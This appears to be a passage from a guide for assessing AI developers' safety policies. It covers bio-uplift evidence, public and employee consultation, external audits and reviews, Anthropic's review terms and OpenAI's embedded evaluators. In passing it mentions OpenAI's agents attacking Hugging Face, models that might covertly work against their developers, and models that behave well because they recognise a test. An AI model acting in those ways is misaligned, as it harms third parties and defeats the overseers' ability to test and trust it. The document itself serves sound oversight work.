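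A developer can still cite the trial in a current policy as a reason to doubt that high scores on biology exams translate directly into success in a laboratory, and can base its tests of new models on the trial's design. It could also use the internet group's 6.6% as a rough baseline for what novices achieve without AI, provided it tests similar people on the same tasks. But it can't use the trial to show that trained biologists, organized teams or people with much more time would get no help from AI, because Hong and colleagues didn't test them.

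Developers may already have more recent evidence. In a reply to a critic, reproduced by Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave "concerning results in bio uplift trials" as a reason for the company's strict filters. These trials test how much AI helps people with biological work. An assessor should ask Anthropic which models it tested, how many people took part and how large the effect was. Although the results support more caution, she should check them as carefully as she would reassuring ones.

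## Checking who was consulted and what their objections changed

Consultation can help justify a safety policy by bringing in information the developer lacks and by giving people exposed to a risk a say in whether they bear it. The 16 employees whom Anthropic surveyed about Opus 4.6 knew things about the model that few outsiders could know, but they couldn't speak for the people a catastrophe would hurt.

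A developer may consult people because of what they know or because its policy affects them. An emergency doctor may know that her region's hospitals would run out of ventilators in the second week of an epidemic, which affects how severe an attack would be. Her neighbour may know nothing about epidemics and still have a claim to be heard, because he would be one of the patients. An assessor should record which purpose a consultation served, since developers can easily present one as the other. For example, a developer might wrongly treat the approval of ten virologists as a city's acceptance of a risk, or a survey of a thousand citizens as proof that a filter works.

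Some consultations neither teach the company anything about its policy nor give the public a say in it. This happens when a company sends a finished policy to its investors and they praise it, or when it asks the public about some other subject.

### Accountability for reasonableness

Health insurers can't pay for every treatment. Rid's *Justice and procedure* discusses a costly chemotherapy that gives two more months of life to about 60% of patients with no other options. The same money could buy more effective treatment for other people, and reasonable people disagree about whether to pay for the chemotherapy. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed that people who can't agree on the answer may still agree on a fair way to reach one. They called their approach "accountability for reasonableness". They introduced it in a 1997 article about insurers, according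 to *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework*, so it covered private companies from the start. *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels and Sabin, 2008) lists Canada, Britain, New Zealand and Sweden among the countries whose health systems explicitly apply it.

The account has four conditions:

1. Publicity: everyone affected can find out what the decision is and the reasons for it.
2. Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on the problem.
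3. Revision and appeal: people can challenge the decision, and new evidence or arguments can change it.
4. Enforcement: a regulator or a voluntary arrangement ensures that the other three conditions hold.

To meet the publicity condition, a developer has to publish both a threshold and its reasons for choosing it. Rid objects that this is too passive, because people who don't know that a decision exists won't look for the reasons. The objection is even stronger for safety policies, since most of the people at risk have never heard of them. The timing of publication also matters. *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* studies an Israeli committee that published its transcripts late, and contrasts it with the US Food and Drug Administration, which broadcast its deliberations on COVID-19 vaccines live. If a developer first publishes its reasons alongside the final policy,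 people can still criticize the decision, but it is too late for them to influence it.

The relevance condition rules out some reasons a company might find persuasive. If a developer weakens a filter because customers find it annoying, a person who isn't a customer can fairly ask why she should face more risk for their convenience. If the filter also blocks vaccine researchers, she could accept that as a relevant reason for weakening it, even if she thinks the developer gives it too much weight.

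Critics find this condition too vague. Rid points out that one of Daniels' definitions is circular because it defines relevant reasons as those that fair-minded people accept, and fair-minded people as those who look for relevant reasons. Somebody also has to decide who counts as fair-minded. Members of the Israeli committee argued against including patients' organizations because their representatives would be biased. An AI company could dismiss its critics in the same way while treating its own staff as neutral, so an assessor shouldn't let the developer decide whose objections are reasonable.

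The comparison with health care is also weakest here. Members of a health plan share a budget, so money saved on one person's treatment can pay for another's. A developer that skips a safeguard keeps the savings or passes them on to customers, and most of the people who bear the extra risk get little of that money. Lack of money is therefore a much better reason for a health service to refuse a treatment than for an AI company to skip a safeguard.

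For revision and appeal, the assessor should ask who can challenge a policy, who hears the challenge and how soon they must reply. An appeal is weak if the executives who wrote a threshold also hear every complaint about it. *Integrating health technology assessment and the right to health*, a study of South African court decisions, adds that tying revision to appeals puts the burden of starting a revision on the people affected. Few people exposed to an AI risk could take on that burden, so the developer should have to reopen its decisions without waiting for a complaint. Rid wants the public involved before the decision as well. Early involvement matters more for catastrophes than for most medical decisions because an appeal after a pandemic comes too late.

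Consultation rules have to be enforceable against whoever makes the final decision. In Kenya, an advisory panel on health benefits had a detailed manual on conduct, stakeholder engagement and conflicts of interest. But *A qualitative evaluation of priority-setting by the Health Benefits Package Advisory Panel* reports that senior politicians never adopted the panel's proposals, and one participant said there was then "nothing to appeal". An assessor should check whether a developer's chief executive can ignore the results of its consultation in the same way.

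Rid would also add conditions of consistency and impartiality. Both matter for AI developers because they profit from their own decisions. Anthropic's survey follow-up would have failed a consistency test because the company questioned only the answers that implied more risk.

Rid reads Daniels as saying that an independent standard first rules out some options, and a fair process then chooses among the rest. Suppose a developer could set its weapons filter at three levels of strictness, and the evidence shows that the loosest level lets too many attacks through. That level would be unacceptable even if people voted for it. If the other two levels both keep the risk within a defensible limit, but the stricter one blocks more legitimate research, the people affected should have a say in which to use.

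### Giving reasons under US administrative law

American federal agencies have had a similar duty for decades. To make a rule, an agency must usually publish a proposal, accept comments from anyone, respond to the significant ones and explain its final decision. A court can overturn a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious".

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983) is the leading case on what the explanation must contain. In 1977 the agency responsible for car safety required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, and estimated that this could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. Manufacturers then planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, but people could easily detach most of these belts permanently. In 1981 the agency dropped the whole requirement because it was no longer confident that the benefits would justify the cost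 of about $1 billion.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Doubts about detachable belts justified no longer accepting those belts, but they didn't justify giving up on airbags, which the agency still thought were effective. The agency had not written one sentence about requiring airbags alone. The car makers offered reasons against airbags in court, but the Court refused to consider them because the agency hadn't relied on them. The Court also held that an agency can act under uncertainty, but can't cite "substantial uncertainty" without explaining the evidence it has and, in general, why it isn't looking for more.

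Following *State Farm*, an assessor should ask whether Anthropic considered excluding sophisticated insiders for the weapons threshold only, and why it rejected that option. This was the obvious alternative to its insider rule, since the company's reasons for excluding those insiders were much better for the weapons threshold than for automated research.

Agencies must also answer the objection people actually raised. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the agency had designed one pollution rule for 23 states and chosen the controls that would be most cost-effective if all of them took part. Commenters warned that it would have to redo the analysis if some states dropped out. The agency responded by adding a clause that kept the rule in force for any states that remained. Twelve states, which accounted for more than 70% of the emissions the agency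 had planned to address, then dropped out. The Court voted 5–4 to suspend the rule for the challengers, finding that they were likely to win because the clause did not answer the objection.

An AI company could sidestep an objection in the same way. If its policy relies on three safeguards and a critic asks what happens when one fails, the company might reply only that the rest of the policy stays in force. That reply leaves out what the critic wants to know, which is whether the other two safeguards are sufficient.

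The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* criticizes the *Ohio* decision because the Court faulted a complex technical rule over "a single oblique reference" in a comment and put its own judgment ahead of that of the agency's scientists. An assessor can avoid that mistake by concentrating on objections that would change the policy's conclusion if they were correct, since a developer doesn't have to answer every comment at length.

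#### What carries over to a private company

Administrative law doesn't bind private companies. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change a policy, but not to invite or answer comments. Still, the reasoning behind administrative law applies well to AI developers. It is fair to expect any organization that exposes strangers to danger to connect its evidence to its choice, consider obvious alternatives, answer serious objections and explain why it has dropped a protection. Stelling and colleagues found that some AI companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. They note that without change logs and stated reasons, outsiders can't easily distinguish a weakened commitment from a legitimate adaptation.

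An assessor has less reason to defer to an AI developer than a court has to defer to an agency. Courts don't substitute their own judgment for an agency's, partly because Congress gave the agency its job and told it what to consider. The car safety agency in *State Farm*, for instance, had to treat safety as its main concern. No legislature chose OpenAI or Anthropic to decide how much danger the public should face, and both companies earn money from the activity their policies govern. A policy that would pass the *State Farm* test has met a minimum standard, but the assessor still has to judge whether its reasons are good enough.

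She also needs to adapt the rule against reasons invented later. If a developer adopts a policy for a weak reason in May and finds a strong one in October, the strong reason may justify keeping the policy, but it doesn't show that the developer reasoned well in May. Dating each reason prevents confusion between whether the policy is justified now and whether the developer had good reason to adopt it.

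### Tracing objections through a policy

An assessor can check a consultation in four steps:

1. List the groups the policy affects.
2. Find out whom the developer asked, when, and about what.
3. Trace each main objection to a change or to a refusal with reasons.
4. Check whether the decision was still open when people commented.

The groups affected by Anthropic's weapons threshold include possible victims in every country, health workers, biologists whose legitimate questions the filters might block, customers, and employees. Nobody can consult all of them, so the assessor should look for groups that bear much of the risk and had nobody to speak for them. The sources Anthropic credited in version 2.2 don't include anyone who spoke for possible victims.

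To trace objections, an assessor can use an item from *Priority setting*, a framework for evaluating health-care decisions: documents that show how an organization responded to requests for change. Anthropic (2023) keeps a public log of changes to its policy, which partly serves this purpose. According to the log, readers commented on version 3.0 after it took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic clarified two passages in version 3.1 on 2 April. The table sets these comments beside Mowshowitz's objection to the same version.

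| Objection | What Anthropic changed | What remains unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold for automated AI research had two possible meanings | Version 3.1 specifies a doubling in the rate of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity | Why doubling is the right level |
| The text was unclear about pausing when the policy doesn't require it | Version 3.1 states that Anthropic remains free to pause | When it would have to pause |
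| Readers must trust Anthropic to judge whether its own argument is strong | Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review | Why Anthropic's executives still make the initial judgment |

The log doesn't connect the change in the last row to Mowshowitz or any other critic, so the assessor shouldn't assume that criticism led to it. She can ask Anthropic why it made the change.

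Anthropic said that neither clarification in version 3.1 significantly changed the policy's substance, but the wording of the research threshold has turned out to matter a great deal. By November, its employees were reporting that AI made them about 12 times as productive. If those reports were accurate and the threshold meant productivity, Anthropic would be far past it. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold as Anthropic defined it, especially since METR measured from a different baseline. Assessors should therefore take comments on wording seriously.

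Dates usually show whether a decision was still open when people commented. If comments closed on Monday and the board approved an unchanged policy on Wednesday, staff had two days to read them. In Kenya, the whole process had to fit into 60 days, which limited how much feedback the panel could take in. It is a better sign if a developer publishes a draft with more than one option before announcing a release date that depends on the choice. Comments on a policy already in force can still improve the next version, as happened with Anthropic's, but by then the public has borne the risk that the first version allowed.

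### What developers have asked the public

The best-documented public consultations by AI developers concern how models should behave, not how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Liao, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example of public consultation, in which Anthropic and its collaborators chose a target population, collected principles from the public, trained a model on them and evaluated it. About 1,000 Americans took part in 2023. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and performed about as well on other tests. This showed that public input can change a model, but the participants weren't deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

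OpenAI's later exercise was about its Model Spec, which describes how its models should respond to users. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with that model about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

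If OpenAI calculated the 80% agreement from pairs of answers, random rankings would agree half the time, so 80% is three-fifths of the way from chance to complete agreement. OpenAI acknowledges that its ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the content of the Model Spec.

OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, deferred others and rejected others on principle or as infeasible. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the proposals it didn't adopt would have allowed tailored political content and erotica for adults. OpenAI said its review had considered dangers that participants couldn't see in single conversations, such as mass manipulation. It also published the participants' responses as a dataset. Explaining why proposals were rejected and letting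 outsiders check the data are good practices that developers could copy for their safety policies.

However, the participants didn't see the final proposals, so they couldn't correct OpenAI's interpretation of their answers. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the rules with the most authority. The survey provides no support for the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Its method would need changes before it could support them, because deciding to accept a catastrophic risk requires weighing principles against each other, and participants judged behaviours separately without doing this.

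### Trustees and employees

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust deals with catastrophic risk. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors. Version 2.2 of the company's safety policy required the board to consult the trustees before changing the policy. Version 3.2, from April 2026, also requires regular briefings for the Trust and gives it powers over external review.

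The trustees are more independent than Anthropic's executives, and briefings help them ask better questions. But consulting the Trust about a change doesn't give it a veto, and the public didn't choose the trustees, so the Trust speaks for the public only in a limited sense. Anthropic's log entries for versions 3.0 to 3.3 record no objection from the Trust and no change it prompted. An assessor should ask for at least a summary of both. If the Trust has never objected, she should find out whether it received drafts early enough to do so.

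Employees often know where practice differs from a policy's assumptions. For example, someone at Anthropic might have known that the weapons filters didn't cover its contractor platforms. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting noncompliance and preventing retaliation, with more channels for reports and a way for staff to ask informally about possible violations.

This channel covers whether Anthropic follows its policy, so an employee who thinks a threshold in the policy is bad has no violation to report. SB 53 is broader in one respect. It requires large developers to give staff who work on critical safety risks an anonymous way to report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the company has broken no rule. But an employee may not be able to show that a weak threshold creates a danger that specific. Developers should therefore let staff object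 to the policy itself and have someone who didn't write it reply.

Any channel for raising objections is useless if employees are too afraid to use it. Until May 2024, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised not to criticize the company. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's equity, and it released former staff from those promises. An assessor can't ask for the names of people who object, but she can ask for totals. If a company reports that it received 12 objections from employees this year, accepted three, refused seven with written reasons and is still considering two, she can ask to read the seven refusals.

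### Does the public know enough?

Most people can't judge a bioweapons test or a security audit, as developers may point out, and an assessor should give no weight to a poll on whether a filter works. But the last step in the argument is whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Virologists have no special expertise in how much danger a stranger should bear for the sake of faster software, and the public can have a view on that without settling the factual steps.

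Experts may also overlook considerations that other people would raise. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities*, a study of a programme to manage waiting times in Ontario, found that the organizers had involved many stakeholders but not the public, so nobody could know whether the public would have chosen the same reasons as the experts or applied them in the same way.

People need information before they can give a useful opinion about risk. A developer could brief a randomly selected panel on the range of estimates, let critics of the company present theirs, and give the panel several days to question both sides. It should also describe the risk in more than one way, since people may react differently to "a 1 in 500 chance each year" and "99.8% safe". The number of lay members also matters, because one citizen among engineers may find it hard to object. *Accountability for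 reasonableness* (Daniels, 2000) cites a study of committees on new medical technologies, in which the single lay member of a cardiac committee was less effective than the three lay members of a cancer committee.

### Staged consultation

A company can also consult people for show. Suppose it receives 40 objections, accepts 36 about wording and rejects the four that would require it to stop training under certain conditions. It can truthfully advertise that it accepted 90% of the objections, although none of the changes limits what it can do. So the assessor should check what each main objection changed instead of counting how many the company accepted.

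Staged consultations usually leave signs that they were staged. The company may have chosen only friendly participants, asked narrow questions, set the launch date beforehand or left the hardest objections unanswered. But even a staged consultation creates a record of what the company knew. California argues that the attack by OpenAI's agents was foreseeable, and in a case like that, a written warning from a consultation could be powerful evidence. The risk of creating such evidence may discourage companies from consulting anyone, which is a good reason for the law to require consultation.

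A genuine consultation may leave a policy unchanged because the objections were mistaken. The assessor can usually tell from the developer's replies whether the consultation was staged, because a developer that took an objection seriously should be able to state it accurately and explain what is wrong with it.

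## Arranging an external review of the reasoning

In an external review, someone outside the company reaches a conclusion and, ideally, publishes it, whereas a developer that only consults people still decides how much weight to give their objections. Companies call several kinds of work a "review", and some of these don't examine the reasons behind a policy. An assessor who wants to commission a review or rely on an existing one should therefore start by reading its terms.

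### Compliance reviews, model tests and substantive reviews

A compliance review checks whether a developer did what its policy says. According to Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, the reviewer can work directly from the policy's text or first turn it into a list of controls and check each one. For example, "We test our models regularly" could become "the company finished a full test within six months of the last one, and the responsible officer signed the results". They suggest that reviewers could be required to point out commitments that are too vague to convert. An assessor of the policy's reasoning should also ask which commitments these are, because a promise that nobody can check does little to support a claim that risk is low.

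In independent testing, outsiders test the model or its safeguards using their own methods. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "robustness" assessment, which includes trying to break safeguards the way an attacker would. Such a test checks one factual step in the developer's argument. If the testers get past a weapons filter in an afternoon, the claim that it stops novices is in serious doubt. If they fail, that supports the claim, but it doesn't show whether the threshold is in the right place or how much risk the public should bear.

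A substantive review examines whether the reasons and evidence support the policy or the conclusions a company draws under it. It is closest to the Forum's "holistic review", which traces the reasoning from test results to a safety conclusion. The reviewer looks for unstated assumptions, circular arguments, selective use of data, and cases where the developer treats a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence that the danger doesn't exist. The Forum concedes that a reviewer who only reads documents sees the system as the company designed it, which may not be how it runs. Such a reviewer could easily have missed the contractor platforms where Anthropic's filters were off. A substantive review therefore also needs some testing and compliance work.

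The Frontier Model Forum also counts outsiders who contribute expertise or labor to the developer's own assessments. Their help can improve the tests a great deal, but it is not a check on the company. When a developer lists its "external assessors", it is worth asking how many did this kind of work.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose combining these jobs. Their auditors would verify a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, with regulations and with the best practice in the industry. They would look at the whole company, since a model can pass every test in isolation and still be dangerous because of poor security or bad decisions by executives. To show how far readers can trust an audit's findings, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels:

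| Level | What it means | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company supplies | Recommended baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less trust in company statements, a view of the whole company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
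| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An assurance level describes only how sure the auditors are of their findings. They might be very sure that a filter blocks 95% of attacks without anyone asking whether the other 5% is tolerable. Comparing a company with the industry's best practice also won't reveal a threshold that every company has set too high. Several of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get more work if auditing became normal. Their experience makes the proposal more credible, but people who don't stand to gain from auditing should also have a say in the final standards.

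### Scope, payment and expertise

A developer can largely determine a review's conclusion by narrowing the question. In 2025, OpenAI ran experiments to test whether an attacker could retrain its model gpt-oss-120b until it exceeded the danger thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. METR (2025) reviewed these experiments and made 17 recommendations. The scope was deliberately narrow, and OpenAI supplied guidelines on which recommendations would fall within it. METR could say that an experiment was too weak to show whether the model stayed below a threshold, but whether the threshold itself was sensible was outside the review's scope.

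When a review has a narrow scope, its report usually accepts the threat model, the threshold or the level of risk without discussing it. An assessor can compare the report with the six steps of the developer's argument and mark any steps the reviewers didn't examine. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors adjust the scope when they find new problems, and choose their own criteria instead of confirming that the company met the criteria it had picked.

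The developer usually chooses the reviewer and often pays it. As Homewood and colleagues point out, auditors want to keep large clients, and a small firm may depend on one client for much of its income. A firm that also sells the developer advice or model tests has another reason to please it. Reviewers also have a reason to be strict, because one that approves everything loses the reputation that made its approval valuable.

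The choice of reviewer matters most when the developer can try several. Suppose a weak argument has a 30% chance of satisfying any one reviewer, independently of the others. If the developer quietly approaches five reviewers and publishes only a favourable report, it has about an 83% chance of getting one (1 − 0.7⁵). An assessor should ask how many reviews the developer commissioned, whether it has changed reviewers, and what happened to any report it didn't publish.

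Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts to prevent this kind of shopping, along with disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and its auditor, in either direction. They also want a body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the company. For instance, developers could pay into a common fund and let an independent body assign the work.

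Few reviewers have all the skills they need. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms high on experience of compliance reviews and low on AI expertise, and they rate specialists such as METR and Apollo Research the other way round. They suggest pairing the two. Pairing makes it less clear who is responsible for each check. The accountants may assume that the specialists checked the biology test, while the specialists assume that the accountants checked who took it. One named reviewer should therefore answer for the overall conclusion.

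A substantive review also needs people who understand how much risk strangers can reasonably be asked to bear. If a report spends 20 pages criticizing the developer's statistics but accepts in one line that the benefits outweigh the risks, the team probably lacked someone who could examine that claim.

### Documents, staff and time

Companies have sound reasons to limit what a reviewer sees. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach banking data belonging to Capital One. A developer can reduce this risk without hiding information from the reviewer by logging which files the reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive ones in a supervised room.

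The cheapest version of a compliance review that Homewood and colleagues describe relies on "structural" information, such as organization charts and published documents. This information shows how a company intends to govern itself, but a reviewer needs internal reports, interviews, monitoring systems and code to learn what the company actually does. If a report's footnotes cite only the company's own publications and summaries, that suggests the reviewer did not examine this further evidence.

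Interviews can reveal a problem only if they include someone who knows about it. Suppose five of a company's 200 safety staff know that a filter doesn't cover some platform. If the reviewer interviews 20 people at random, the chance of meeting at least one of the five is about 41%. If the company picks the 20, the chance could be zero, even if nobody means to hide anything, because managers tend to choose the people who know the official account best. The remedy is to let the reviewer pick some of the interviewees and to let any employee come forward.

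Employees may also withhold information because they fear retaliation, own shares that would lose value after a bad report, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. Like a consultation, a review can create evidence for a later lawsuit. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, protection for whistleblowers and a clear statement of what staff may tell the reviewer. Such a statement takes almost no effort to provide, so leaving it out is hard to excuse.

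Reviewers with good access may still have too little time to use it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in the end, or at most 18 person-days. Because there was so much material, they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. To their credit, they disclosed this in their report. If a report leaves this out, an assessor can compare the volume of evidence with the number of days and people, and ask how much of the evidence a person read.

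### Redactions, publication and the duty to answer

A company may need to remove trade secrets or dangerous details from a published review. Readers can cope with this as long as they know where the gaps are and whether those gaps affect the conclusion.

The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research conducted a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August 2026. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two groups had agreed that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that they couldn't independently disclose the redactions. Readers of such a summary can't tell whether a topic is missing because the reviewers found it unimportant or because the company cut it. METR and Redwood expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

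A company can get factual errors corrected without having a veto over the reviewer's conclusion. METR's 2025 review of the gpt-oss experiments included a note that a nondisclosure agreement had required METR to submit the post to OpenAI for "review and approval". A veto can affect a report even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer who expects the company to object to a sentence may soften it in advance. METR was right to disclose the condition at the top, since readers could then take it into account.

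In the least demanding option Homewood and colleagues describe, the company only acknowledges that a review took place, so it could truthfully advertise that it had been reviewed even if the review went badly. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, and sometimes to regulators, and a summary to everyone else. They would also attach conditions to each finding and withdraw it once those conditions no longer hold. For example, a conclusion about a filter might lapse when the company replaces the filter.

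Developers most often avoid the last obligation, which is to respond to the reviewer's findings. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities METR and Redwood found that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups said they hadn't verified the fixes. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word on the point the review was supposed to check. A better contract would give the developer 30 days to accept or reject each serious finding in writing, with reasons, and would let the reviewer comment on the reply.

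The contract should also state what happens while the reviewer's objections remain unanswered. For compliance reviews, Homewood and colleagues consider delaying certain development or deployment decisions until the company complies in key areas. For a substantive review, the contract could similarly delay a wider release until the company has answered any critical objection to the argument for it. Without such a rule, a company can publish a damaging review and go ahead with the release anyway.

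### Section 3.6 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has written more of these terms into its policy than most developers would need to. The terms are in section 3.6 of version 3.4, which covers external review of the company's risk reports. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment and says it will work towards seeking comprehensive public review.

#### When a review is compulsory

An external review is required if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out too much for an outsider to assess its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that too much is missing. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version hides too much.

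Anthropic decides whether a model has passed the threshold that triggers an external review. If it concludes that a model is just below the threshold and redacts most of its evidence, outsiders can't check the conclusion. They need a reviewer most in that case, but Anthropic isn't required to have one. This gap already matters because METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had passed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could close the gap by requiring a review whenever it redacts the evidence that a model is below the threshold.

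Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to partly close this gap by requesting a review of all or part of a risk report, which Anthropic must then arrange. The Trust must also approve the reviewers. Anthropic's change log lists these powers, but no request appears in the log or in the entries in version 3.4. This is weak evidence that the Trust hasn't made one, because a change log records amendments and the Trust may ask for a private review. An assessor should ask the Trust how often it has used each power and whether it has turned down a reviewer.

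#### Who reviews, and what they see

Reviewers must have significant experience testing for dangerous capabilities and know how such tests can mislead, for instance when a model behaves well because it recognizes a test. The reviewing organization, the people doing the work, and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the work and their superiors also can't have close personal relationships with anyone at the company.

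Anthropic also wants reviewers with an incentive to be candid. Its example rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. Read literally, that would allow a firm that gets 90% of its income from AI developers. The section sets no rule about who pays the reviewer, so the Trust should ask about fees before it approves a reviewer.

Anthropic's terms on redaction are unusually good. Reviewers see everything in the report except what Anthropic must remove to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and Anthropic can't withhold something from them just because it is sensitive. But they are entitled to see only the report, and Anthropic says only that it expects to spend some time on follow-up questions. When METR judged the February report, it found Anthropic's private evidence useful but still relied on its own tests. A reviewer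 with only the report might be able to conclude only that its evidence is inadequate.

Anthropic can also divide a report among several reviewers by expertise, as long as someone sees each part. This makes it easier to find experts, but a reviewer who reads the misalignment section may assume the security section is sound without ever seeing it. At least one reviewer should therefore read the whole argument.

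Under Anthropic's timetable, the external reviewers usually start after the executives have made their decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and any plans that depend on it, then pass it to the board and the Trust. Within a week, Anthropic sends it to the external reviewers and asks for comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to move the external review ahead of the board's and may later require this, which would be one of the most valuable changes it could make.

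#### What reviewers report

The reviewers have to say whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with its key claims and how Anthropic could reduce the risks. They also assess the redactions, including what kind of material is missing, whether the stated reasons are good, whether the balance between secrecy and openness is reasonable, and whether anything missing is relevant to their disagreements. Anthropic asks them to put this in a public report of their own. Apart from confidential information, they can publish what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them.

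These are the right questions for a substantive review. A reviewer could conclude that Anthropic's threat models leave out a likely route to harm, or that its benefits don't justify its risks, and could say so in public. The company hopes that reviewers' judgments will carry weight with the public and its employees, but the section doesn't require it to reply, so there is no date by which to expect an answer.

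### The embedded evaluators of late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. This was attractive because an evaluator working inside a company can look for things its published documents don't mention.

Anthropic's embedded evaluator is Accenture, a consulting firm large enough that it is unlikely to depend on one AI developer for its survival. Homewood and colleagues name Accenture as an example of a consulting firm, and they rate such firms high on risk management and on handling sensitive information, but low on AI expertise and on experience of compliance reviews. Their 2025 ratings cover the whole category, and an individual firm can hire specialists. An assessor should ask who is on Accenture's team, what they may read, who pays them, whether the firm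 also earns money from Anthropic's products, and whether it can publish a finding that Anthropic dislikes.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors on 16 November. Three assess AI models for safety risks, while the fourth, Goodfire, studies models' internal workings.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
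| Goodfire | The inside of models during training, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | METR sets priorities within that run; a further assessment awaits agreement on scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

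Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is a good example of how to disclose a review's terms. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and desks. Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

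Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because the Hugging Face attack came out of OpenAI's own testing, so a finding about an internal model could be the one the public most needs. The board committee would see such a finding, but the people exposed to the risk would not.

Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms protect against gossip while still letting readers see where OpenAI refused to confirm something.

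#### Criticism of the access, and OpenAI's answer

Critics say none of this is what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR proposed.

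OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right about Altman's promise, since Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The lack of standards that OpenAI points to is a fair reason to begin with small pilots, but it doesn't answer the critics' objection, because there were no standards when Altman made the promise either.

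Restricted access to staff and messages matters more for some tasks than others. Transluce can judge whether a test of deception is any good without reading Slack. The restrictions handicap Apollo much more, because it has to assess the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and employees are quite likely to have discussed odd incidents in messages that never reached a formal log.

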